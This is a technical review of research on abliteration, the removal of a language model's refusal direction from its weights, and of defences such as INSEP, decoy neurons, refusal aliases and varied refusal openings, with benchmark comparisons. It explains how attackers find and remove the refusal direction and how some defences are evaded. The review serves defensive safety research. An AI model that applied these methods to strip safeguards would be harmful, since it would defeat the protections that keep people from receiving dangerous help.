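Moving h a small step against this gradient pushes it towards w_r and away from the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes h towards the same vector for every harmful prompt, whether it concerns malware or fraud. Varying the openings means that training pushes the activations for different prompts towards different vectors.

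Actual training changes h only through the weights. Labunets therefore took one small training step on the first word of a reply, recorded how the activations changed, restored the weights and repeated this for the next prompt. In a middle layer, steps on refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

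The match is only partial. In that layer, the main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. The overlap between the other directions depended more on which prompt collection he used than on whether the target was a refusal. His calculation covers only the first word and only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or training on preferences.

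OLMo's developers have released checkpoints from each stage of training, so the effect of ablation can be compared across stages. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely refused, and ablation had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused nearly all the harmful prompts tested, and Labunets found a direction whose removal reduced refusals. The direction was very similar after later stages, but removing it reduced refusals more. The stages differ in data and methods as well as order, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the increase.

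### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix M and computes its stable rank:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular axes, listed from largest to smallest. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Its ordinary rank is 2 because its rows span two dimensions, but its stable rank is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.11, because nearly all of its size lies along one of them. With rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), the stable rank is (9 + 9)/9 = 2.

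Labunets subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the activation for each harmful prompt, then computes the stable rank of the results. For sets of 60 prompts, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3, so most of the difference between the harmful prompts and the harmless average lay along very few directions.

The first words of the training refusals have a stable rank too. Represent each one as a row with a 1 in the column for its token and zeros elsewhere. For N refusals, the stable rank is then

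N / (number of refusals with the most common first word)

If 80 refusals all begin with "I", the ratio of all refusals to those with the most common opening is 80/80 = 1. If they use eight openings ten times each, the ratio is 80/10 = 8. If half begin with "I" and the other half use four openings ten times each, it is only 80/40 = 2. Adding rare alternatives to a common opening therefore changes the ratio little, so the developer has to use the openings about equally often.

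### What varied openings achieved

Labunets first computed gradients, without changing the model, for 80 harmful prompts paired with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the gradients, but in the last layer the increase soon levelled off because the model's own predictions stayed the same.

In a simplified case, this limit keeps the stable rank below 2, however many openings the refusals use. Suppose the model is certain to begin with "I", while the training refusals use m other openings equally often. Each gradient, written in terms of tokens, is then +1 for "I" and −1 for the intended opening. Because all the gradients share the +1 for "I", their stable rank is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1 for one opening, 1.6 for four and 1.88 for sixteen. In a real model, the output vectors and the earlier layers change these numbers. In this experiment,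 the gradients in a middle layer had about 2.3 times the stable rank of those in the last layer.

He then sorted harmful prompts by how their replies in the dataset begin, and built nine sets of 80 prompts with increasingly varied openings. On sets where the activations had a higher stable rank, ablation raised the harmfulness of the replies less and reduced refusals slightly less. But the experiment involved no new training, and because the sets contain different prompts, topic or difficulty could account for some of the effect.

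In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals for each copy used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in equal numbers. He compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions, because a model that refuses more has more refusals for ablation to remove. With more openings, the stable rank of the activations rose and ablation removed fewer refusals.

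He also tracked two of the copies throughout training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.55 in the copy with 8 openings and 0.375 in the copy with 16. If these rates cover the 40 training questions, those drops are 22 and 15 refusals. In both copies the drop was largest early on and shrank with more training, so the amount of training matters as well as the wording.

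An attack that removes 15 of 40 refusals is still serious, and Labunets warns that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence. He tested only attacks that remove one direction. A higher stable rank means that the signal extends further into other dimensions, but an attacker may be able to remove those too. His attacker had an unusual advantage, though, because he estimated the direction from the same prompts he then used to measure the attack. Removing a direction estimated from other prompts might do less damage.

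His account could also explain why extended refusals work. They start with an overview of the topic ("Email spoofing involves…"), so their openings vary across the training data. If this variety is what protects the model, the ethical reasons and the extra length may contribute little, and short refusals with balanced openings might work about as well. Neither study compared such short refusals with long ones that all begin "I'm sorry", which would separate the effect of varied openings from that of the reasons and length.

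### Building safety into pretraining

Both of these methods start from a model already trained on a large body of unfiltered text. Safety pretraining changes that text instead. A research group released several versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, that differ in how they handle unsafe material. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the resulting refusals survive ablation.

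They compared six of these versions with four widely used models: the standard SmolLM2, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4-9B. With an original and an ablated copy of each, they had 20 systems. Each system answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 classified the replies as refusals or not. The safety-pretrained versions gave these results on harmful prompts:

| Training data | Effect of ablation on refusals |
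|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Refusals fell |
| Only text that classifiers rated safe | Refusals fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material | Many refusals lost, from the highest starting level |
| The same, plus tags that mark harmful content | Small change |
| The same rewritten data, plus refusal dialogues but no tags | Smaller effect than without the dialogues |
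| All of these measures | Smallest change |

Filtering and rewriting the text did not protect refusals on their own. The version trained on rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the attack, but then lost many of those refusals. Adding tags or refusal dialogues helped, and combining all of these changes helped most. Agnihotri and colleagues think that varied safety signals spread through more of the model's activations, while training only on a narrow style of refusal concentrates them. Refusals to harmless prompts stayed rare throughout.

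In their summary, they conclude that training on refusals alone is easy to undo, but none of the six versions tests refusal training by itself. The version with refusal dialogues also has filtered and rewritten text, and the dialogues made it more robust. The repository names suggest that the version with all the measures used a later edition of the fine-tuning data, so combining the measures may not be the only reason it did better.

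The sample is also small. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Agnihotri and colleagues give no error bars and did not repeat the runs. Their choice of GPT-5 as judge is better supported. Two people labelled the replies of all 20 systems to ten prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200, and GPT-5's verdicts correlated with theirs at about 0.98. A keyword filter reached only about 0.75, partly because it counted disclaimers in helpful answers as refusals.

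### Whether the attack removed the right direction

The attack itself raises a more serious doubt because, as described, it removes the difference in means between the classes. Agnihotri and colleagues say that they subtracted each class's own average from its activations, pooled the results, and took the first principal component, the axis along which the pooled points vary most.

Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 4) and (4, 6), and two harmless ones have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference in means is (3, 4). Subtracting each class's average leaves the points (0, −1) and (0, 1) in both classes, so the first principal component is (0, 1). Removing that component from the original activations leaves the harmful prompts at (4, 0) and the harmless ones at (1, 0), which are still easy to tell apart.

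In a real model, the axis of greatest variation might still affect refusal, for instance if some harmful prompts activate it much more strongly than others. The attack reduced refusals on several models, most of all on Llama-3.3, but had no effect on Qwen3-14B, which is probably not immune to ablation. When Brugere and colleagues attacked Qwen3-14B with four kinds of weight edit and with prefilling, the undefended model had the second-lowest combined score for safety and quality among their eight models. If the code used by Agnihotri and colleagues matches their description, some of the safety-pretrained models may have kept refusing because the attack missed the direction that mattered for refusal.

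Counting refusals may also miss the main benefit of filtering the training text. The judge counted any attempt to answer as a non-refusal, even if the answer was useless. A model that has seen little harmful material may stop refusing after ablation and still have little harmful information to give. Kuo and colleagues argue that lasting protection requires removing such knowledge. This experiment could have tested that claim by also scoring how helpful each answer was.

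## Degrading the attacker's estimate of the direction

Training on extended refusals and varied openings changes what a model writes, and may make the refusal direction harder to find as a side effect. Four methods from 2026 are designed mainly to make it harder to find. INSEP retrains the model until the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that the difference in means would give. Decoy direction optimisation, refusal aliases and Bait-and-Recover instead put a misleading signal into the activations that the attacker averages.

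### How INSEP measures separability

Let U be a set of harmful prompts and S a set of harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues estimate r̂ from their difference in means at the last token of the prompt. They then reduce each prompt x to a single number, p(x) = r̂ᵀh(x), its component along r̂. The separability of the two sets at a layer is

d = (mean_U(p) − mean_S(p))² / (var_U(p) + var_S(p))

The numerator is the squared gap between the two averages, and the denominator measures how widely each set scatters around its own average. So d is large when the two sets form tight, distant clusters and near zero when they overlap. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering d by shrinking all its activations, since halving them would divide both the numerator and the denominator by four.

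INSEP computes d at every layer and, by default, trains against the layer where d is highest. It re-estimates r̂ for every batch, as an attacker could after every update. The training adjusts a low-rank adapter on the matrices that write to the residual stream.

### Choosing the prompts that are easiest to tell apart

Each training step draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random and keeps the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart. INSEP has to fix an axis before choosing them, because activations have more dimensions than the batch has prompts, and some direction would therefore separate almost any selection perfectly. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average and scores each prompt by its position on that axis.

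The best selection is always a run of consecutive scores, so the search can skip nearly all of the roughly 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts from 128. Suppose four harmful prompts score 2, 5, 6 and 20, the harmless ones average 0 with a variance of 1, and the method may keep two harmful prompts. Keeping 5 and 6 gives a separability of 5.5² / (0.25 + 1) = 24.2. Keeping 6 and 20 gives a larger gap but a much larger variance, so the separability is only 13² / (49 + 1) = 3.4. A run of 64 can start at 65 places in each sorted list, which leaves 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations to check.

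### Preserving refusals and ordinary answers

A defender could make the two kinds of prompt overlap by destroying the model's ability to recognise harm, but the model would then stop refusing. INSEP therefore adds three terms that preserve its behaviour:

L = λ_d d(θ)/d(θ₀) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

Here θ stands for the adapter's weights and d(θ₀) for the separability before training, so the first ratio starts at about 1. R is the average negative log-likelihood of the original model's refusals to harmful prompts. C is the same quantity for the original model's answers to harmless prompts. P covers refusals that follow an agreeable opening, to prepare the model for prefill attacks. The method draws these openings at random from 86 phrases. The default weights are 4 for separability, 4 for refusal, 2 for compliance and 2 for refusal after an opening.

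As in fail-closed alignment, the original model writes the target replies, and the method discards any that answer a harmful prompt or refuse a harmless one.

Brugere and colleagues started with 1,627 harmful prompts and expanded them to 5,056 by paraphrasing them and translating them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca. In an early comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, a larger collection of 50,050 harmful prompts gave a worse overall result, mainly because the model refused more harmless requests.

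### How much the prompts overlap after training

The following measurements come from layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The figures for trained models are averages over four training runs.

| Training steps | Gap between averages | Spread within each group | AUC along r̂ | AUC, whitened classifier |
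|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.39 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.596 | 1.000 |
| 150 | 0.09 | 1.33 | 0.584 | 0.998 |
| 900 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

If the spread is the same in both groups, the separability before training is 2.13² / (0.39² + 0.39²), or about 14.9. After 150 steps, the default length, it is 0.09² / (1.33² + 1.33²), or about 0.002. The smaller gap accounts for most of this change, since the separability would have fallen to about 0.027 even if the spread had stayed at 0.39. However, the gap at 150 steps varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation as large as its average.

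Training also makes the attacker's estimate less stable. Before training, directions estimated from separate sets of 300 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Afterwards it was about 0.8, and in the middle layers the length of the difference in means fell from 2.37 to 0.22. But 0.8 is still high, because two random directions in the model's 2,048-dimensional activation space would have a similarity close to 0, so an attacker would find roughly the same direction each time. Noise in the estimate can't fully explain why the attack fails, so the direction that remains must also matter little for refusal.

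### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The last column of the table shows that a different linear classifier still separates the prompts almost perfectly. It uses the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(mean_U − mean_S)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the prompts vary little.

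A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the averages differ by 1 along one axis, where each group has a standard deviation of 10, and by 0.5 along a second axis, where each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in means is (1, 0.5), which points mostly along the noisier first axis, and the separability along this difference-in-means direction is only about 0.008. The whitened direction is almost exactly (0, 1), where the averages are five standard deviations apart and the separability is 12.5.

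If the defended model used this whitened direction to decide whether to refuse, an attacker could remove it instead. Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, with the same layer, strength and estimation prompts for both directions:

| Model | Direction removed | AUC along the direction | Harm score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
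| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

Removing the whitened direction from the defended model had almost no effect, even though that direction separates harmful from harmless prompts nearly perfectly. In the undefended model, too, removing the direction that separated the prompts better did less damage. A direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts without controlling whether the model refuses.

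Brugere and colleagues think the whitened direction tracks the content of the prompts, because it already separates harmful from harmless ones at the first layer, before the model has done any of the processing that leads to refusal. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and have little in common with the harmful ones, so a direction that tracks only topic could separate them. Harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones would make a harder test.

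The result is compatible with Kuo and colleagues' suggestion that a model must keep the two kinds of prompt apart to refuse. The INSEP model keeps them apart, but not along the direction that ablation removes.

This experiment removed one direction at a time from one small model. On the undefended model, removing the whitened direction raised the harm score from about 0.08 to 0.395, so a direction that separates prompts well can carry part of the refusal signal. The INSEP result rules out only two directions, and another one might work.

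The attacker's choice of prompts mattered little on this model. Most of the attacks estimated the direction from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data, which could have favoured the defence. When the attacker used CatQA, a separate set of prompts, the AUC along the estimated direction rose to 0.65, but the harm score was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

### What each part of INSEP contributes

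Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B several times, changing one part of the method each time. The table gives harm scores under four attacks, then two measures of reply quality. The "several directions" attack removes a set of directions, each fitted to a different cluster of harmful prompts. Heretic is a free program that automates the weight edit and searches for effective settings.

| Version | Ablation | Several directions | Heretic | Prefill | Coherence | Over-refusal |
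|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 99.0% | 5.1% |
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Random prompts and layer | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 99.3% | 6.6% |
| No refusal term | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.156 | 0.008 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| No prefill term | 0.270 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.062 | 99.6% | 5.9% |
| No separability term | 0.381 | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 99.6% | 4.8% |
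| No separability term, random choice | 0.430 | 0.448 | 0.381 | 0.009 | 99.8% | 5.4% |
| No compliance term | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 58.7% | 29.2% |
| No compliance or refusal term | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 61.1% | 30.5% |

The separability term makes the largest difference to safety. Removing it raises the harm score under ablation from 0.052 to 0.381. This is still less than half the undefended model's score of 0.801, so training on refusals accounts for much of the protection. Against several directions, however, the version without the term did worse than the undefended model.

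Training on agreeable openings also helped against ablation: dropping that term raised the harm score to 0.270. In DeepRefusal, however, ablation remained ineffective even without the harmful openings. The compliance term keeps the model usable. Without it, harm scores under ablation were lower, but only because about four in ten replies were incoherent and the model refused nearly a third of harmless requests.

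The search for the most separable prompts added relatively little. Choosing prompts and layers at random doubled the harm score under ablation, but only to 0.110, and barely changed the other results. As written, the algorithm uses the selected prompts only in the separability term, so the choice of prompts should have no effect once that term is removed. The differences between the two versions without the term are therefore probably due to chance. Retraining can change the results noticeably. Another set of runs with the full method and the same settings scored 0.171 under Heretic instead of 0.076.

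### Planting a decoy

INSEP moves refusal away from the estimated direction by retraining the model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO), by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, leaves the refusal mechanism in place and adds a much larger signal for the attacker to find instead. DDO rewrites the few MLP neurons that contribute least to the residual stream.

In the models they studied, each of these neurons takes two readings of the stream, passes one through a smooth gate, multiplies the two and writes the product back along a fixed output vector. DDO points both readings at the refusal direction r̂ and makes the output vector u perpendicular to it. If a is the component of the neuron's input along r̂, the neuron adds

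s β a² σ(βa) u

where s and β are adjustable strengths and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Because the output grows roughly with the square of a, the neuron responds far more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones.

For example, let s = β = 1, and suppose a is 4 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones. The neuron writes 16 × 0.98 = 15.7 on harmful prompts and 1 × 0.73 = 0.7 on harmless ones. With r̂ as the first coordinate and u as the second, the averages are (4, 15.7) and (1, 0.7). Their difference is (3, 15), so the attacker's normalized direction is about (0.20, 0.98), which lies almost entirely along the decoy.

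Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how far the removed directions can overlap with refusal:

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

An overlap of 0 means the removed directions are perpendicular to refusal, and 1 means they share a direction with it. The attacker removes k directions, and σ_k is the strength of the kth strongest decoy. ρ is the size of everything else in the attacker's data, and ρ_R is the size of the part along refusal. The bound holds only when σ_k is larger than ρ. In the example, k = 1, σ₁ = 15 and ρ = ρ_R = 3, so the overlap is at most 3/(15 − 3) = 0.25, and the true overlap is 0.20.

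Resisting the removal of more directions requires more decoys, which have to share a total strength B, so the kth decoy can have a strength of at most B/√k. With B = 15 and four directions to protect against, each decoy has a strength of 7.5, and the bound rises to 3/4.5 = 0.67. The proof also assumes that the decoys are perpendicular to every direction the model uses to refuse, but DDO makes them perpendicular to a single estimate.

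Refusal may not survive even when the overlap is small, because removing a difference in means always makes the two averages equal at the point where the attacker measured them. In the example, both averages become (0.82, −0.16), so their refusal components no longer differ. The decoy helps if the model writes its refusal signal after the ablation has removed the decoy. If a later layer writes (4, 0), removing the attacker's direction leaves (3.85, −0.77), which keeps 96% of the refusal component.

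This may be one reason the position of the decoys matters. When only a few layers control refusal, Muhamed and colleagues recommend putting the decoys before those layers, because decoys inside them can disrupt ordinary refusals.

### Training and testing the decoys

DDO freezes all the original weights and adjusts the output vectors with gradient descent on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. One term in its loss preserves refusals, and another keeps replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. A third simulates ablation on the defended model and rewards it for behaving the same afterwards. The fourth favours first words such as "Sorry" over "Sure" on harmful prompts. Without it, the model can satisfy the other terms by agreeing to help and then refusing halfway through the sentence.

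The simulated ablation resembles the ones in ReFAT and ART, but here it affects only the decoys. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over four variants of standard ablation, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts each model answered when not under attack.

| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR, DDO | XSTest, undefended | XSTest, DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.8% | 94.8% | 91.6% |
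| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 5.0% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 8.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% |

MMLU scores fell by at most 1.3 points. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers also removed a direction associated with refusing harmless requests. This raised XSTest compliance to 99.2% and lowered the attack success rate to 1.0%.

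One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences in the study. The claimed saving of 30 to 450 times is based on single runs. The researchers also tried 15 settings for each of two ways of installing the decoys, which would take about an hour per model at two minutes per setting.

Perpendicular decoys with random output vectors barely worked on Llama-3-8B, where directional ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time. The success rate was 43.2% without the simulated ablation and 41.8% without the term for the first word.

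Several purely linear edits meant to hide the refusal direction also failed once the attacker estimated the direction again. After one such edit, which rotated the direction, the attack still succeeded 68% of the time. If an edit turns every activation h into Mh, for some matrix M, the difference in means changes from r to Mr, so the attacker can find the new direction by repeating the estimate. DDO's neurons respond nonlinearly, so the decoy doesn't simply move the original signal.

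The protection weakens when the attacker removes more directions. With one group of decoys, the attack's success rate rose from 4% for removing one direction to 39% for removing 16. Four groups protected better against the removal of 16 directions, but in a separate experiment they raised the success rate for removing one direction from 10% to 27%. In that experiment, removing 16 directions succeeded only 5% of the time even with a single group, so the benefit of extra groups is uncertain.

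The decoys were also less effective against attackers who search or re-estimate. On Llama-3-8B, the search-based attack Heretic succeeded on 18.0% of requests, down from 88.7% without a defence. When the attacker removed a direction and estimated another up to eight times, the success rate against a version with eight groups of decoys reached 65%. Repeated re-estimation is also a problem for trained defences. RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations during training, did best in that test, but the attacker still succeeded 58% of the time.

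### Replacing the refusal signal with aliases

Truong's method, AMRA, also edits the weights without retraining, but it moves the refusal signal instead of adding a larger one. For each chosen matrix W that writes to the stream, AMRA finds a direction R associated with refusal and draws a random vector A, called an alias. In the version that replaces one direction, the new matrix is

W̃ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

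with R and A written as rows. If the original matrix writes a vector y, the new one measures how much of y lies along R, subtracts that part, and adds the same amount of A.

For example, let R = (0.6, 0.8), y = (2, 1) and A = (0.05, −0.02). The amount along R is 2, so the new output is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) + (0.1, −0.04) = (0.9, −0.64). This is the result of ordinary directional ablation, (0.8, −0.6), plus a small random signal in place of the part removed. In a real model the alias is longer than R. Its 4,096 entries have a standard deviation of 0.025, so its length is about 1.6, while R has length 1.

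Later layers would not recognise the alias as a reason to refuse, so AMRA also corrects the matrices that read from the stream. It records their inputs with and without the first edit, as the rows of two matrices X_p and X_c. It then changes each reading matrix to

W_new = W + WM

M = (X_c − X_p)ᵀUΣ⁻¹Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of X_p, which breaks its variation into perpendicular axes. In this formula, Σ holds the sizes of those axes. AMRA keeps only the largest, 8 for Llama-3-8B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B. The correction is a least-squares fit that makes the matrix respond to the altered input roughly as it did to the original.

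This disguise may fail because each alias is a fixed vector. Harmful and harmless prompts still differ along it, so an attacker could find it by computing a new difference in means. But if AMRA draws a separate alias for every matrix, as the notation suggests, the signal would spread over many nearly perpendicular directions, and an attacker who removes only one would miss most of them.

AMRA chooses R by centring the activations and then applying principal component analysis. If it centres each class on its own mean, R could miss the difference between the class means altogether. The attack that Agnihotri and colleagues describe has the same problem.

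Truong estimated the attacker's direction again after applying the defence and obtained these results:

| Model | Defence | Refusal score, no attack | Refusal score, ablated | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.03 | 5.69 | 70.2% | 69.1 |
| | AMRA | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8% | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 7.12 | −16.01 | 56.2% | 74.1 |
| | AMRA | 7.20 | −1.31 | 33.6% | 69.3 |

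The refusal scores look like log-odds, for which a positive number means that refusal is more likely than not. On that reading, the attack left the undefended Llama with about a 99.7% chance of refusing, so it barely worked even without a defence. Coalson and Hong's version of ablation worked on most requests to the same model. AMRA's gain of 2.16 points on Llama therefore says little about how it would hold up against an effective attack. (A conference version, in which Truong, in *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, calls the method APRA, gives the same gain for Llama-3.1-8B.)

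AMRA made the attack much less effective on Gemma. But a score of −1.31 would still correspond to only about a one-in-five chance of refusing, and the defence lowered the model's score on school mathematics by two-fifths. Brugere and colleagues reimplemented AMRA on Qwen2.5-7B and measured a harm score of only 0.041 under ablation, but nearly half of the defended model's replies were incoherent.

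### Adding a false signal and cancelling it

In *Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a "bait" adapter distorts the activations at the layer where the attacker estimates the direction, and a "recovery" adapter at the next layer restores them. The training rule controls how each adapter learns, so that the bait can corrupt the estimate without changing the model's behaviour. The developer then merges both adapters into the weights and releases an ordinary model file.

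Gao and colleagues tested the defence against Heretic on four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, counting only edited models whose outputs had a KL divergence of at most 0.10 from the original's. Averaged over the four models, the lowest refusal rate Heretic's search reached was 16.25% without the defence and 71.75% with it. They attribute most of the remaining weakness to "global" direction estimates, which probably means a single direction applied throughout the model. A bait that distorts one layer would do little to an estimate taken at another layer.

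### Whether the weakness is gone or only hidden

If removing some direction still stops the defended model from refusing, the defence has only hidden the weakness. DDO does this by design. It leaves the original refusal mechanism in place, and its decoy neurons depend on the refusal direction to detect harmful prompts. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a different defence based on deception, also describes DDO as targeting the attack's direction estimator. AMRA moves the signal but, as Truong acknowledges, does not strengthen it.

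Hiding the direction also requires keeping the original model private. Truong intends AMRA for developers who have not yet released their weights, since anyone with the unprotected model can ablate that instead. DDO's threat model also assumes that the original weights are unreleased. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could harden models before redistributing them, but this would give little protection if the original is already public. The same limit applies to INSEP.

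The case that INSEP removes the weakness is stronger. Removing the difference in means or the whitened direction did not stop its Llama model from refusing, and neither did removing a direction estimated from unfamiliar prompts. But all these directions come from average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. An attacker could instead search for a direction by gradient descent, which had some success on the fail-closed Llama-3-8B even though removing the difference in means did not. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against such a search.

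Brugere and colleagues tested an attack that removes several directions fitted to local clusters. On four of the eight INSEP models, it was the most effective of their five attacks. INSEP reduces separability along one direction at a time, so this attack can use differences that INSEP's training never targeted. The researchers suggest reducing separability along several axes at once, but have not tried it.

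Some removal methods may not depend on an estimate of the direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tests ARA, a method in the Heretic software, and reports its results separately from those of direction-based ablation. If attackers switch to methods that don't estimate a direction, a decoy or an alias may no longer mislead them.

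## Defences compared under the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from the developers of each defence, who chose their own attacks, models and judges. Brugere and colleagues surveyed these evaluations. By their count, no earlier defence against abliteration had been tested against more than one kind of ablation attack, compared with more than four other defences or tested on more than five models. Nearly all papers on new attacks tested them only on undefended models.

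The count is a little strict. DeepRefusal's developers tried several ways of estimating the direction, but the survey treats these as one attack. *Decoy Direction Optimization* tested its decoys against several kinds of ablation, but it appeared after Brugere and colleagues ran their experiments. Still, the published figures were hard to compare. Ablation succeeded on 10.4% of requests to Llama-3-8B with ReFAT and on 49% of requests to Gemma-3-1B with ART, but the two tests also used different prompts, judges and success criteria.

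### Models, attacks and repeated runs

Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences against five attacks on eight chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Phi-4 (14B) and Qwen3-14B. Four of the defences target abliteration: ReFAT, ART, AMRA and their own INSEP, which makes harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. The other three, representation rerouting (RR), latent adversarial training (LAT) and Booster, protect against a wider range of attacks.

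Four of the attacks edit the weights:

- Plain ablation is the standard weight edit, with one difference-in-means direction.
- Affine concept editing (ACE) removes a direction but adds an offset based on the average for harmless prompts, much like the variant that Yu and colleagues used for ReFAT.
- The self-organising map attack (SOM) fits a four-by-four grid of points to the activations for harmful prompts and removes a set of local directions.
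- Heretic searches automatically for the best layer, strength and number of directions, with 200 trials per model.

The fifth attack, prefilling, leaves the weights alone.

The attacks estimated their directions on each defended model, from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For plain ablation, ACE and SOM, the researchers tried many layers and kept the one that removed the most refusals without changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. They measured harm on CatQA, a separate set of harmful questions, with a version of the StrongREJECT classifier that rates each reply from 0 to 1.

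They trained every defence three times on each model and repeated plain ablation, ACE and SOM with three different samples of prompts. This gives nine harm measurements for each of those attacks and three each for Heretic and prefilling, a total of 33 per defence on each model. The repetitions matter because a defence can work in one training run and fail in another.

### Why a low harm score can mislead

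Gibberish, evasions and blanket refusals all get the same low harm score as a proper refusal. On six of the eight models, at least one defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but each time the defended model had become much less useful. Llama-3.2-1B with LAT had a harm score of 0.003 but also refused 87% of harmless prompts. Gemma-2-2B with AMRA scored 0.007, but only 17% of its replies answered the question.

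Some of these failures are subtle. When a user asked for help with a controversial headline for a blog, an ART model replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. On Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers found 163 evasive replies of this kind among ART's answers to 500 harmful prompts. They then either asked the model to continue or repeated the request, to check whether the evasion was a first step towards helping. None of the 163 follow-ups produced a harmful answer, and 159 repeated the same evasion word for word. The model was safe on these prompts only because it had stopped giving useful replies.

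To account for this, Brugere and colleagues combine harm with measures of reply quality and general knowledge:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU₀)

Here harm is the average over the five attacks, and MMLU₀ is the undefended model's MMLU score. Because the formula uses the lowest of the three quality measures, a low refusal rate can't offset incoherent replies. The last factor doesn't increase when MMLU rises above MMLU₀.

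On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are:

| | AMRA | INSEP | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.504 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Directness | 0.527 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| 1 − over-refusal | 0.670 | 0.936 | 0.949 |
| Share of MMLU retained | 0.848 | 1 | 1 |
| Composite | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

AMRA's composite is (1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.848, or about 0.42, and INSEP's is (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. AMRA had the lowest average harm of all seven defences on this model, but its composite is lower than the undefended model's because nearly half its replies failed to answer the question.

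AMRA's result also varied greatly between runs. The standard error of its composite on this model was 0.197 over three runs, compared with 0.016 for INSEP. AMRA replaces the refusal signal with random vectors, so some draws may do much more damage than others.

### Average results over eight models

The table gives the average harm score under each attack, followed by the overall average and the average composite. AMRA's figures cover seven models, because Phi-4 combines three matrices that AMRA needs to edit separately.

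| Defence | Plain ablation | ACE | SOM | Heretic | Prefill | Average harm | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| RR | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.308 | 0.563 |
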